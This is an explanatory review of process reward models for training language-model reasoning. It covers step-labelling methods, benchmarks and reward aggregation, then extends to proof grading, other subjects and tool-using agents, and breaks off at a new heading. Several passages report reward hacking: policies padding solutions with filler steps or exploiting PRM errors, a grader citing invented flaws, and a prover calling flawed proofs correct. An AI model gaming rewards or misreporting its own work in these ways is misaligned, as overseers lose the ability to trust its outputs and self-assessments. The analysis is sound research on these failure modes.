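Human labels are expensive, so to get more from each one, OpenAI mainly showed labellers wrong solutions that its current process reward model (PRM) rated highly. In a smaller simulation, this selection made the labels about 2.6 times as useful. The labels may be less useful for other models, since they cover only one model's mistakes. And because labelling stopped at the first negative step, the resulting dataset, PRM800K, has almost no examples of a solution recovering from a mistake, which newer reasoning models often do.

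### Labels from sampled continuations

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, replaced the annotators with a calculation. The method takes a problem with a known answer and a partial solution. A model called the completer finishes the solution several times from that point, and a program checks the final answers. If $c$ of $N$ continuations are right, the step gets one of two labels:

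$$y_{\text{soft}} = \frac{c}{N} \qquad y_{\text{hard}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } c \ge 1 \\ 0 & \text{if } c = 0 \end{cases}$$

Suppose a school buys 15 boxes of 24 pencils and shares them equally among 40 pupils, who each use 3 a month, and the question is how many months the pencils will last. The right answer is 3. With eight continuations per step, the labels might be:

| Step | Right answers | Soft label | Hard label |
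|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Multiply the boxes by the pencils in each box. | 6/8 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 2. 15 × 24 = 360 pencils. | 6/8 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 3. 360 ÷ 40 = 8 pencils per pupil. | 1/8 | 0.125 | 1 |

Step 3 is wrong, since 360 ÷ 40 is 9. Seven continuations carried the error forward, but one redid the division and reached the correct answer, which is enough to give the step a hard label of 1.

More sampling makes hard labels worse in such cases. If the completer recovers from an error 10% of the time, the chance of at least one success is 34% with four continuations, 57% with eight and 81% with sixteen. Wang and colleagues saw this effect when they checked hard labels against 160 steps they had labelled by hand. Hard labels from their best completer were 86% accurate with four continuations and less accurate with more.

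Soft labels get closer to the true success rate as the number of continuations grows, but a strong completer can also make them too high for a wrong step. If it checks its work and repairs the division in six of eight attempts, step 3 gets 0.75, the same as the correct step before it. The label measures how often this completer still reaches the answer, not whether the step is right. A weak completer causes the opposite error on hard problems, where a valid step gets 0/8 because the completer cannot finish the solution.

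Wang and colleagues trained their PRM on hard labels because these were more convenient and worked about as well as soft labels. This was reasonable in 2023 but is riskier with completers that routinely correct themselves. In Wang and colleagues' tests on MATH problems, training on the automatic labels produced a better PRM than training on PRM800K. They attribute this to the larger number of automatic labels and to the mismatch between the GPT-4 solutions in PRM800K and the open models' solutions that the PRM had to score.

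Sampling also takes a lot of computation. *Math-Shepherd* labelled about 440,000 solutions, which comes to about 21 million continuations at six steps per solution and eight continuations per step. *From Static to Dynamic* (Ma, Qi and colleagues, 2025) starts with six continuations and adds more, up to about 32, only where the success rate remains uncertain. Solutions chosen with its PRM were correct up to 76.2% of the time on MATH500, but the paper names MATH500 as a source of its training problems, so that score may be inflated.

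### Rewarding progress

A step can have a high success rate without contributing anything. If the policy restates the pencil problem after step 2, the success rate stays at 6/8, and the restatement gets the same soft label as the multiplication. OpenAI's annotators had a similar problem early on. When they built solutions one step at a time, they often ended up in long runs of reasonable steps that barely advanced the solution.

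*Rewarding Progress* (2024) therefore scores the change that a step makes. A separate model, the prover, plays the part of the completer. If $V^{\mu}(s)$ is the prover's chance of success before the step and $Q^{\mu}(s,a)$ its chance afterwards, the score is

$$A^{\mu}(s,a) = Q^{\mu}(s,a) - V^{\mu}(s)$$

In the pencil example, the restatement scores 0. The correct multiplication in step 2 also scores 0, because the completer could already do it reliably. Step 3 scores 1/8 − 6/8, or −0.625.

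What the score can detect depends on the prover. A prover that always solves the problem or always fails, whatever the starting point, can't show whether a step helped or hurt. Using the policy as its own prover adds no new information, because outcome rewards already estimate the policy's chance of success. The method credits each step with the policy's chance of success after it plus $\alpha$ times the prover's progress score.

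Search with a PRM trained to predict progress was more than 8% more accurate and 1.5 to 5 times as compute-efficient as picking the best of $n$ solutions with an outcome reward model. The paper leaves open how to choose new provers automatically as the policy improves. The scores also depend on how often the prover recovers from errors, as *Math-Shepherd*'s labels do.

### Step scores from outcome labels

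PRIME, a 2025 method by Cui and colleagues, needs no step labels at all. It trains a second language model, $\pi_\phi$, to tell right responses from wrong ones, and defines the score of each token as

$$r_\phi(y_t) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a fixed reference model and β is a constant. Training raises the total score over all tokens for right responses and lowers it for wrong ones. With β = 1, a token scores log 2, or +0.69, if $\pi_\phi$ gives it a probability of 0.6 and the reference model gives it 0.3. It scores −1.39 if $\pi_\phi$ gives it 0.1 and the reference model gives it 0.4.

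This model needs only labels for whether each answer is right or wrong, so developers can keep updating it on the policy's latest responses during training. But the labels constrain only the total of a response's token scores. Adding 1 to one token's score and subtracting 1 from another's leaves the total the same, so the lowest scores may not fall on the mistake.

Experiments with a different kind of PRM suggest that outcome labels are better for teaching a model to choose among answers than for teaching it to find errors. Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, trained PRMs on human step labels, outcome labels or both. Without the step labels, accuracy in choosing among finished solutions fell only from 74.4% to 74.2%, but the score on ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find the first mistake in a solution, fell from 65.8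 to 56.2.

Their own PRM also allows for recovery. For each step it predicts a break probability $\alpha_t$, the chance that the step puts an error into valid reasoning, and a repair probability $\beta_t$, the chance that it fixes an earlier error. If $p_t$ is the probability that the reasoning contains no unresolved error after step $t$, then

$$p_t = p_{t-1}(1-\alpha_t) + (1-p_{t-1})\,\beta_t$$

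Suppose the reasoning is sound with probability 0.9, and the next step has a break probability of 0.7 and a repair probability of 0.1. The score falls to 0.28. If the policy then corrects itself in a step with a break probability of 0.1 and a repair probability of 0.8, the score returns to 0.83. When Gan and colleagues set the repair probability to zero, average accuracy after reinforcement learning fell from 65.4% to 63.2%.

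### Critiques before scores

Some PRMs reason before they score. Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Process Reward Models*, call them generative PRMs. The model reads the problem and the steps so far, writes a critique of the latest step and then decides whether the step is right. Its score is often the probability of "yes" relative to "no":

$$r_t = \frac{e^{q_{\text{yes}}}}{e^{q_{\text{yes}}} + e^{q_{\text{no}}}}$$

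Here $q_{\text{yes}}$ and $q_{\text{no}}$ are the raw scores that the model gives the two words. Values of 2 and 0 give a step score of 0.88.

A model that writes a critique of each step can redo a calculation before accepting the result, and some versions write code to check it. Writing critiques makes scoring slower. At 300 tokens per step, critiquing a 20-step solution takes 6,000 tokens, which may be longer than the solution. Training also requires good critiques or step labels, although *LeanPRM* describes one system, RL Tango, that trains its critic from outcome rewards alone.

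A strong model can also label steps for a smaller PRM, but how reliable its labels are depends on what it is asked to judge. *PRO-Step* (2026) used QwQ-32B to label the steps of models that search documents for answers. On a sample of 50 attempts, the researchers' labels agreed with QwQ-32B's 84% of the time. In an audit with frontier models, Cohen's kappa was 0.82 for steps that gave an answer, 0.52 for searches, and only 0.12 for reasoning steps, where the labeller had to decide whether the reasoning added useful new information. Reasoning steps made up only a tenth of the audit, so this figure is imprecise, but it suggests that "useful" is much harder to label consistently than "correct".

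### Finding the first error

ProcessBench, which appeared in 2024, contains 3,400 solutions to mathematics problems, from grade-school to olympiad level. Experts marked the first error in each or confirmed that it had none. If $a_{\text{err}}$ is a model's accuracy in locating the error in faulty solutions and $a_{\text{ok}}$ its accuracy in recognizing sound ones, the score is

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,a_{\text{err}}\,a_{\text{ok}}}{a_{\text{err}} + a_{\text{ok}}}$$

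A PRM that never reports an error scores 0, even though it is right about every sound solution. A PRM that locates half of the errors and recognizes 90% of the sound solutions scores 64.

*Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) reports that existing process reward models (PRMs) typically failed on problems harder than those in GSM8K and MATH, the datasets most of them had trained on. General language models simply prompted to critique each step did better.

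Small PRMs can still do badly. In *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained PRMs with 1.5 billion parameters on *Math-Shepherd*'s data. These averaged 24.6 across four parts of ProcessBench and three training methods. Most PRMs judge a step without seeing what follows, so Zhang and colleagues added a second pass that reads the steps in reverse order, which raised the average to 30.2. That is a 23% increase. The paper reports an average relative gain of 37.7%, but very low starting scores inflate that figure. Gan and colleagues' PRM from September 2026 has 4 billion parameters and scores 65.8, but its size and training data also differ, so the higher score can't be attributed to its method alone. It still misses many errors or identifies the wrong step.

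PRMs sometimes miss errors in steps that sound reasonable. *Let's Verify Step by Step* gives an example. Alice and Bob each have a bag with one ball of each of five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, and Bob then moves a random ball back. The question is how likely the bags are to end up with the same contents. One step in a solution is that there are five ways to exchange balls of the same colour, because there are five colours. There are ten, because Bob's bag holds two balls of the colour Alice chose. The PRM accepted the step and the wrong answer that followed.

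OpenAI's researchers picked this example, so it doesn't show how common the problem is. Zheng and colleagues also describe CoLD, a method for correcting PRMs that favour longer steps, which suggests that both the form and the content of a step can affect its score. Stronger evidence would come from rewriting the same steps in more and less confident language and measuring how the scores change.

### Turning step scores into a reward

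How a training algorithm combines step scores affects what the policy learns to write. Reinforcement learning usually credits an action with the sum of the rewards that follow it. Suppose a PRM gives 0.9 to any step that looks sound. A correct three-step solution totals 2.7, while a response with six harmless restatements and one error that scores 0.2 totals 5.6. Summing the scores can therefore let the policy get more reward by adding easy steps than by getting the answer right.

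*DeepSeekMath* normalizes step scores within a group, which reduces the reward for filler steps but doesn't remove it. A filler step that scores above the group's average still adds to the advantage of every token before it. Exact progress scores would remove this reward, because they add up to the prover's final chance of success minus its initial chance, and a restatement changes neither.

Another fix is to use the lowest step score instead of the sum, which gives the correct solution 0.9 and the padded one 0.2. PURE, a method that Gan and colleagues describe, credits each step with the lowest score among the steps that follow. Cheng and colleagues, who developed PURE, report that training with summed scores collapsed almost immediately.

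Scoring a solution by its lowest step score makes the result sensitive to the PRM's false alarms. If a PRM wrongly rejects 2% of sound steps, a flawless 50-step solution has a 64% chance of containing at least one rejected step. The policy may then learn to write fewer steps, or to pack several into one. Multiplying the step scores has the same weakness, and it also lowers the scores of long solutions even without false alarms, since fifty steps at 0.99 multiply to 0.61. The rule makes little difference when choosing among finished solutions. OpenAI's PRM selected correct answers 78.2% of the time with the product and 77.6% with the minimum. The choice matters more in training, because the policy can adapt to the rule.

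Developers can also restrict when the step scores count. Posterior-GRPO, a 2025 method for training on programming tasks, rewards the reasoning only if the final code passes its tests. In simplified form, with an outcome reward $o$ of 0 or 1 and a process reward $p$ between 0 and 1, the total is

$$R = o\,(1+p)$$

A wrong response gets 0 however good its reasoning looks, and a right one gets between 1 and 2, so the policy gains nothing by writing persuasive reasoning for a wrong answer. The rule also ranks responses when the whole group is right, but it gives no signal when the whole group is wrong, which is where step scores could help most.

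VeriGate, which Gan and colleagues adapted for their experiments, does the opposite and uses the PRM only when every response to a prompt is wrong. The PRM's mistakes therefore don't affect prompts with at least one right answer. On the remaining prompts, however, the policy learns from wrong answers that the PRM scores highly.

The simplest option is to add the two rewards. In *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026) trained a very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on GSM8K with GRPO, varying the weights on the two rewards. Before training, the model solved 33.1% of the test problems when it answered directly.

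| Weight on the steps | Weight on the answer | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 63.7% |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 61.1% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 57.4% |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 49.3% |
| 0 | 1.0 | 53.8% |

Rewarding only the steps worked best, by nearly 10 points. But the process reward was the share of the policy's steps that matched a calculation in a written reference solution, not a score from a PRM, so it used information about each problem that the outcome reward did not. In GSM8K, the last calculation usually produces the final answer, so the process reward partly covers the answer too. Palandye and colleagues suggest that the dip at a weight of 0.1 came from a conflict between the two rewards, but chance variation between runs could also explain it.

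The policy trained only on steps wrote much longer solutions and sometimes repeated steps, despite a penalty for solutions more than 1.5 times as long as the reference. Scoring by the share of steps that match can also reward repetition. If three of five steps match and the program counts repeats, adding two more copies of a matching step raises the share from 60% to 71%. On 45 questions, only 22% of the step-trained policy's solutions were logically well formed, compared with 40% for the answer-trained policy and 60% for the 0.9 mixture. These results contradict the abstract's claim that process rewards produced more valid steps.

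### Why DeepSeek abandoned PRMs

Several DeepSeek researchers co-wrote *Math-Shepherd*, but DeepSeek's January 2025 report on R1 listed PRMs among its unsuccessful attempts. The report gave three reasons. First, steps are hard to define in general reasoning. Second, it is hard to tell whether an intermediate step is right, since automatic labels may be poor and manual labeling doesn't scale. Third, policies exploit PRMs, as they do other learned reward models, and retraining these models takes substantial resources. DeepSeek thought PRMs were useful for ranking responses and guiding search, but not worth the extra computation in large-scale reinforcement learning. The report gave no measurements for these attempts.

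Later methods partly address these problems. PRIME scores tokens, so it doesn't need a definition of a step. Zheng and colleagues describe AdaptiveStep, which divides the text where the model's confidence changes. Neither method establishes what counts as a meaningful step in a legal argument or a research plan, and using PRMs for such tasks raises further problems.

Labels have also improved. Gan and colleagues used only a fifth of PRM800K, supplemented by easily obtained outcome labels, and Qwen's researchers improved automatic labels by keeping only those on which different methods agreed. ProcessBench scores suggest that errors are still common.

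*Math-Shepherd*'s results directly support the objection about retraining. Before reinforcement learning, its PRM chose the right answer to 37.3% of MATH problems, and a majority vote did so for 35.1%. After the policy had trained on the PRM's rewards, the PRM reached 41.1% and the majority vote 42.3%. Wang and colleagues conclude that the original PRM was no longer good enough for the stronger policy. PRIME's continual updates address this problem, although its step scores are not checked directly.

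*Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues that any learned PRM gives a policy the same opportunities to exploit step scores that RLVR removed from the scoring of final answers. The minimum rule and the restrictions on when step scores count reduce what the policy gains from exploitation, but it can still find steps that the PRM wrongly accepts. Only a program that checks the steps themselves avoids this, and no such program exists for most reasoning.

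### Process and outcome rewards at equal compute

In *Math-Shepherd*, training Mistral-7B with a reward after each step raised its accuracy to 84.1% on GSM8K and 33.0% on MATH, compared with 81.8% and 31.3% with an outcome reward model. The comparison does not count the computation spent on millions of continuations. It also uses a learned outcome model, although a program could have checked the answers directly.

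Gan and colleagues provide a better comparison, since their outcome reward came from a verifier and every method had the same starting policy, prompts and optimization budget. The PRMs scored steps only when all responses to a prompt had failed. These are the average scores on six mathematics benchmarks, with AIME, one of the six, shown separately:

| Training | Six benchmarks | AIME | The other five |
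|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.2 | 23.3 | 66.3 |
| Outcome reward only (GRPO) | 63.0 | 23.3 | 70.9 |
| PRM trained on human labels | 59.0 | 16.7 | 67.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM | 63.3 | 31.1 | 69.7 |
| Gan and colleagues' PRM | 65.4 | 38.9 | 70.7 |

A poor PRM did worse than no PRM, and the best one beat GRPO by 2.4 points. That lead comes entirely from AIME, a small test. GRPO was slightly ahead on the other five benchmarks. The PRM may help mainly with the hardest problems, where whole groups fail most often, but the result needs to be repeated on a larger set of hard problems.

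An equal optimization budget also does not mean equal compute, because the budget excludes training the PRM and running it on the policy's responses. *Rewarding Progress* reports 1.5 to 5 times better efficiency for the computation it counts, but these figures are for search with a fixed policy. So none of these experiments establishes that process rewards work better than outcome rewards in training at equal total compute. A fair test would give the outcome-only run as much extra compute as the other run uses for labels, PRM training and step scoring. The outcome-only run could use it to sample more responses per prompt, which would also leave fewer groups with no successful response.

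## Process rewards for proofs, professional questions and agents

Most step rewards in mathematics still depend on a known final answer. There is no answer key for a question such as whether a tenant should withhold rent because the heating has failed, so the reasoning behind good advice is harder to score.

For example, there is no longer a known answer to check sampled continuations against. A judge could score the finished replies instead, but its scores would be noisy, so detecting the effect of one step could take many replies.

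Steps also have no agreed boundaries. In a legal argument, a single point may run for several paragraphs or share a sentence with others. And a step can be useful without being true or false. For example, "Check what the lease says about repairs" is a decision about where to look, and its value depends on what the lease turns out to contain.

### Grading whole proofs

A mathematical proof often has no final answer to compare with a key, but each step either follows from what came before or doesn't. Proof assistants such as Lean can check the steps with certainty if the proof is in a formal language, but a proof in ordinary prose needs a reader to check it.

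Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a language model to be that reader. They collected 17,503 competition problems, generated proofs with an existing DeepSeek model, and had mathematicians score a sample. A complete and rigorous proof gets 1, a sound proof with minor errors or omissions gets 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed one gets 0. The grader writes an analysis of the proof and then predicts the score. If the mathematicians' score is $s$ and the grader's is $s'$, the grader's reward is

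$$R_{\text{score}} = 1 - |s' - s|$$

The grader can earn this reward with invented criticisms. If a proof deserves 0.5 because of a gap in its third step, the grader can predict 0.5, cite a nonexistent error in the fifth step, and still get full reward. The researchers therefore trained another model, a "meta-verifier", to check whether the grader's criticisms are real and justify its score. Mathematicians supplied the training labels for this model too. The researchers then multiplied the grader's reward by the meta-verifier's rating of its analysis, so an invented criticism can reduce the reward to zero.

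The average rating of the grader's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in the scores. But the meta-verifier both supplied the reward and measured the improvement, so some of the gain may come from analyses that the meta-verifier rates higher but that are no better.

The grader then provided the reward for a prover, the policy that writes the proofs. Shao and colleagues had noticed that a prover asked to assess its own proof tended to call it correct even when the grader easily found flaws. They therefore required a self-assessment after every proof and rewarded both parts:

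$$R = 0.76\,R_{\text{proof}} + 0.24\,R_{\text{score}}\,R_{\text{meta}}$$

Here $R_{\text{proof}}$ is the grader's score for the proof, $R_{\text{score}}$ measures how close the prover's own score is to the grader's, and $R_{\text{meta}}$ is the quality of the written self-assessment. A badly formatted response earns 0. A worthless proof earns 0.24 if the prover accurately explains why it is worthless, and 0 if the prover claims it is perfect. A perfect proof with an accurate self-assessment earns 1.

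As the prover improved, its mistakes became harder to find, and the grader needed new training examples. Shao and colleagues automated the labelling by running the grader many times on each proof and using the meta-verifier to confirm the criticisms. If the grader has a 20% chance of finding a particular flaw in one run, it has a 97% chance of finding it at least once in 16 independent runs, but extra runs don't help with a flaw it never notices. The automatic labels replaced human ones in the last two rounds of training. Shao and colleagues report that these labels agreed well with experts, but they don't give a figure.

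The final model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. On the 2024 Putnam, a competition for undergraduates, it scored 118 out of 120, and the best human score was 90. Mathematicians checked the proofs, so these results don't depend on the model's own grader. To produce them, the system ran a large search on each problem, starting with 64 proofs and 64 analyses of each, then refining the best proofs for up to 16 rounds. The scores therefore don't separate the effect of the training from that of the search, or show how much the meta-verifier contributed.

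The grader gives one score to the whole proof, so the prover still gets no signal about which tokens caused a mistake. The score also covers only the proof in the final response, not the exploration that led to it.

Proofs fall between checkable and open-ended work. No simple program can grade a proof written in prose, but readers share a strict standard, and one confirmed gap is enough to reject a proof. Shao and colleagues also assume that a proof is probably valid if repeated searches find nothing wrong. Searching for errors is a poor test of advice to the tenant, which could contain none and still leave out the risk of eviction.

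### Judging steps in other subjects

A PRM that learned only to recognize bad algebra might still recognize a bad legal inference. Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *VersaPRM*, tested this on MMLU-Pro, the multiple-choice test in many subjects. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote 16 solutions to each question, and each solution voted for its answer. In a weighted vote, a solution counts for more if the PRM gives its weakest step a high score. These are the percentages of right answers:

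| Subject | Plain vote | Weighted by *Math-Shepherd*'s PRM | Weighted by Qwen2.5-Math-PRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 62.4 | 64.1 | 67.2 |
| Physics | 58.5 | 61.9 | 61.5 |
| Law | 35.9 | 37.2 | 36.3 |
| Philosophy | 44.8 | 44.7 | 45.2 |
| Biology | 75.4 | 75.4 | 75.7 |

The PRMs helped in mathematics and physics but hardly at all in philosophy or biology. Each subject has at most 150 questions, so the gains of 1.3 and 0.4 points in law amount to about two questions and half a question.

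Zeng and colleagues then trained their own PRM, VersaPRM, on 84,098 solutions to MMLU-Pro questions in 14 subject categories. A larger Llama model labelled the solutions by looking for the first bad step. In law, VersaPRM improved on a plain vote by 7.9%, compared with 1.3% for Qwen's PRM. Training on several subjects therefore seems to help a good deal.

The labels depended heavily on information that open-ended tasks lack. The labelling model received the right answer to each question and definitions of good and bad steps. When the researchers checked 90 solutions by hand, they agreed with 83% of its "no error" verdicts and 70% of its "error" verdicts. Without the answer and the definitions, the model could not reliably recognize sound reasoning, and agreement with its "no error" verdicts fell to 7%, or about 2 of 30 solutions. The experiment removed both at once, so it doesn't show which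 mattered more.

Zeng and colleagues did this checking themselves, so it doesn't show whether a lawyer or physician would accept the labels. They used VersaPRM only to choose among finished answers and guide searches for new ones, not to train a policy.

Symbolic logic offers cleaner labels, because a program can check whether a conclusion follows. In *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models*, Chi and Wang (2026) start with a valid chain of deductions, corrupt one step and recompute everything after it. After a symbolic prover confirms that the corrupted step is invalid, they translate the chain into ordinary language. Each example therefore has a known first error, and the later steps follow naturally from it.

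Training on this data raised Llama-3.1-8B's average score for choosing among answers to logic questions from 0.528 to 0.591. It helped much less with finding mistakes in mathematics. The average F1 score on ProcessBench rose from 4.1 to 10.0 with 5,000 training examples and to 19.2 with 20,000, while Gan and colleagues' PRM, which was trained on mathematics, scored 65.8. Learning to judge steps in logic therefore transferred only weakly to mathematics, and legal and medical reasoning are even less like symbolic logic.

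Chi and Wang also found that the best general model they tested, Gemini 3.1, judged 94.1% of steps correctly but located the first error in only 82.5% of chains. They take this gap as evidence that finding the first error is a distinct skill. But the gap could also arise because finding the first error requires several correct judgments in a row. If the first error is in step 5, the model must judge all five steps correctly, which it would do only 74% of the time if its mistakes were independent.

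### Comparing steps with a reference chain

The likelihood rewards for whole answers can also be applied to single steps. *P2S* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does this without human step labels or a separate reward model. The policy is first given the question and its reference answer, and generates several chains of thought. *P2S* then selects the chain after which the reference answer is most probable under the policy, and uses it as the reference chain.

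The policy then answers the question normally. The program cuts its reasoning into segments of equal length, which avoids having to decide what a step is. A segment scores well if the reasoning up to that point makes some later part of the reference chain more probable:

$$r_i = \max_t \big[\log \pi_\theta(s_t \mid q, p_i) - \log \pi_\theta(s_t \mid q, p_{\text{masked}})\big]$$

Here $q$ is the question, $p_i$ is the reasoning up to the end of segment $i$, and $s_t$ is the reference chain from point $t$ onwards. The second term uses a masked version of the same reasoning, so reference text that is just as probable without the reasoning adds nothing to the score. If the log-probability of the rest of the reference chain is −36 with the reasoning masked and −30 with it visible, the segment scores 6. The last segment is scored by the probability of the reference answer instead. Later segments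 count more, which leaves the policy room to explore early on. As in VeriGate, the process reward applies only when every response in the group is wrong.

Zhong and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on DROP, a reading test that requires counting and arithmetic, and separately on questions from medical exams. The scores below are average accuracies, in percent, according to three model judges:

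| Training | DROP | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.5 | 21.8 |
| Imitation, then GRPO | 68.4 | 22.4 |
| RLPR (likelihood of the answer only) | 67.6 | 22.9 |
| P2S | 70.7 | 24.3 |

The medical result is weak. With 2,000 test questions, the 1.4-point gap between P2S and RLPR could easily be chance. Whether P2S improved on the untrained model also depended on the judge. It scored 5.1 points higher than the untrained model when judged by Claude and 3.5 points higher when judged by GPT-4o, but 1.2 points lower when judged by the small verifier from *General-Reasoner*.

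On DROP, choosing the reference chain at random was worse than using no process reward. Accuracy fell from 70.7% to 66.2% with a random reference chain, and to 68.4% without the process reward. The selection rule doesn't check that the reference chain is sound. A chain that only asserts the answer could make the answer very probable, and a valid argument that takes another route might score badly.

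Each question in Zhong and colleagues' work has an objectively correct answer of at most 50 characters. They call the questions open-ended because the wording of an answer can vary. A treatment plan would need a much longer reference answer, and another good plan might share little of the reasoning in that reference.

### Criteria for the reasoning itself

Rubrics can grade a chain of thought as well as a final response. In their survey, Chen and colleagues say the main reason to grade the chain of thought is to catch right answers that rest on flawed reasoning. The criteria are hard to write because a habit such as exploring alternatives may help on one problem and waste time on another.

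Sheng, Ma and colleagues (2026) introduce a method called RLCER in *Reinforcing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Self-Evolving Rubrics*. It samples several responses to a mathematics problem, and the policy writes criteria for the reasoning, such as avoiding tangents. A separate frozen model checks which chains of thought meet each criterion. A criterion counts only if meeting it has a correlation above 0.2 with getting the right answer.

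Suppose four of eight responses are right. If three of the right responses and one of the wrong ones meet a criterion, the correlation is 0.5 and the criterion counts. If two right and two wrong responses meet it, the correlation is 0 and the criterion is dropped. The policy also earns a reward for proposing criteria that count, which pushes it to replace those that every response already meets.

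RLCER averaged 48.3% over seven mathematics, science and medical tests with an 8-billion-parameter model, compared with 46.9% for ordinary RLVR. With a 4-billion-parameter model, the averages were 42.9% and 42.1%. These are small gains for a method that requires additional sampling and grading.

In another run, Sheng and colleagues removed the reward for right answers and used only the criteria. Accuracy still improved, whereas with random rewards it didn't improve and later dropped suddenly. The criteria therefore carried information, but some of it came from the answer key, which the researchers had used to decide which criteria counted. On an open-ended task, a judge's score would have to replace the key. If the judge favoured long replies, criteria that encourage length would count. Sheng and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know whether their method works without verifiable answers.

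Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LongTraceRL*, use more concrete criteria. They generate questions that require following a chain of eight links between Wikipedia pages, then hide the relevant passages among distracting documents, for a total of up to 128,000 tokens. Because they built the chain, they know which people, places and works a sound answer should pass through. In one of their examples, a model relies on the song "Love Game" when the chain runs through "Just Dance", an error that an outcome reward can't detect because the model still gives the correct answer, "Moroccan-Swedish".

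The process reward is the share of the expected names that appear in the response, divided by the highest share in the group. It makes up 30% of the total reward, but a wrong answer gets a total of 0 however many expected names it lists. A right answer that mentions half as many expected names as the response with the most gets 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85.

| Model | Before training | Outcome reward only | With the process reward |
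|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 53.3 | 53.7 | 59.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Qwen3-8B | 42.7 | 42.9 | 43.8 |
| Qwen3-30B | 60.5 | 62.3 | 63.7 |

These are average scores on five tests of reasoning over long texts. The process reward added 5.3 points for the smallest model but only 0.9 and 1.4 for the others. Lin and colleagues reported the best checkpoint from each run and ran three of the five tests only once, so the smaller differences may not be reliable. A model can also mention a name without using it correctly. The reward needs a known chain of evidence, which nobody has for a new research question.

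### Scoring an agent's actions

An agent's work divides naturally into actions, such as searching, opening a file or calling another tool, so it is clear where each step begins and ends. The program running the tools also records what each call returned, which gives a judge some evidence beyond the policy's own account. It is still hard to decide whether a search was worth making.

In *Improving Multi-Turn Tool Use with GRPO*, Dumitru, Rane and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-14B at Scale Labs on 3,000 tasks involving tools such as calendars, email and customer databases. Each task had its own rubric. Claude Sonnet 4.5 read the sequence of tool calls and their outputs and marked each criterion as passed or failed. The reward was the share of essential criteria that the agent met.

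On MCP Atlas, a benchmark of similar tasks, the average share of criteria covered rose from 23.5% to 30.4%. The share of tasks that scored at least 0.5 rose from 15.8% to 31.9%, and the share that scored at least 0.75 rose from 7.7% to 17.3%. The trained agent repeated fewer calls and learned to finish, whereas the original often ran until it hit the limit on actions. Some of the improvement may therefore come from stopping in time to answer.

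One task shows why partial credit can help. The agent had to compare the number of billing complaints in two periods, find out when the person who wrote a particular comment had last logged in, and calculate a customer feedback rate. It identified the commenter and found the login date. It then looked for customer feedback in a finance tool, downloaded a company's share prices, and reported that billing complaints had fallen by 100%. A reward given only for a fully correct result would be 0, but a rubric can still give credit for finding the login date.

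Dumitru and colleagues argue that without partial credit most training batches would provide no signal, because more than 85% of attempts don't fully solve the task. The failure rate alone doesn't show this. If each attempt succeeded 15% of the time, a group of eight attempts would contain at least one success 73% of the time. Their claim holds only if the successes are concentrated in a few tasks.

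The rubrics also mix criteria about actions with criteria about results. The report includes no run with only one kind, so the improvement can't be credited to process rewards specifically. Scale sells training data and uses the report to promote this dataset, so an independent replication would be useful.

In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026) scored one type of action: rewriting a user's question as a search query. The researchers, from the investment company Vanguard, had experts grade about 100 rewrites and explain their grades. They turned the explanations into four criteria: keeping the user's meaning, keeping names and other key details, being specific, and being well formed. A frozen model then used these criteria to reward every rewrite during training, so little expert time was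 needed.

They combined the rubric with a score for the passages that the search returned, and trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with GRPO. Recall@3 is the share of questions for which one of the top three passages contains the answer:

| Method | Recall@3 | Groups with different rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Original question, no rewriting | 71.9% | |
| Rewriting, all-or-nothing reward | 68.0% | 6.5% |
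| Rewriting, graded search score | 71.9% | 41.4% |
| Rewriting, graded search score and rubric | 74.0% | 44.6% |

The graded search score gave the policy a signal on six times as many prompts as the all-or-nothing reward, but its rewrites were no better than the original questions. Only the version with the rubric beat them, by 2.1 points on 9,000 test questions, a gap unlikely to be chance. Changing the rubric's share of the reward from 15% to 45% made almost no difference. A finer reward thus helps only if the differences it detects reflect quality.

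Despite the paper's title, the experiment used Natural Questions, a dataset with known answers. Bansal and colleagues say their reward needs no reference answer for each query, but the search score depends on whether a passage contains that answer. For a financial firm's own documents, an expert or another model would have to decide which passages answer the question.

### How open-ended were these tasks?

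Every one of these methods had access to something firmer than a general impression of quality:

| Work | What the reward or labels relied on | What the researchers tested |
|---|---|---|
| Shao and colleagues | Mathematicians' scores | Competition proofs |
| Zeng and colleagues | Correct options | Multiple-choice questions |
| Chi and Wang | A symbolic prover | Logic and mathematics |
| Zhong and colleagues | Short reference answers | Reading and medical exam questions |
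| Sheng and colleagues | Correct mathematics answers | Mathematics and exam questions |
| Lin and colleagues | Known answers and chains of evidence | Questions about long texts |
| Dumitru and colleagues | A rubric for each task | Tasks with tools |
| Bansal and colleagues | Known answers and an expert rubric | Search queries |

The agent tasks come closest to open-ended work, since an agent can complete them in many ways. But the example about billing complaints still requires particular numbers and dates. The proofs have no answer key, but they must meet a stricter standard of correctness than almost any professional task.

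None of these experiments used step rewards to train a policy on advice, strategy or essays for which several conflicting answers could be good. The experiments support process rewards where people can specify the necessary evidence or recognize a definite error. For the tenant's question, a convincing test would be to train one policy with rewards for the reasoning and another with rewards for the final advice alone, using the same total compute for each. Housing lawyers would then compare the advice without knowing which policy wrote each reply.

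## Whether feedback on reasoning reduces errors, invented facts and false confidence

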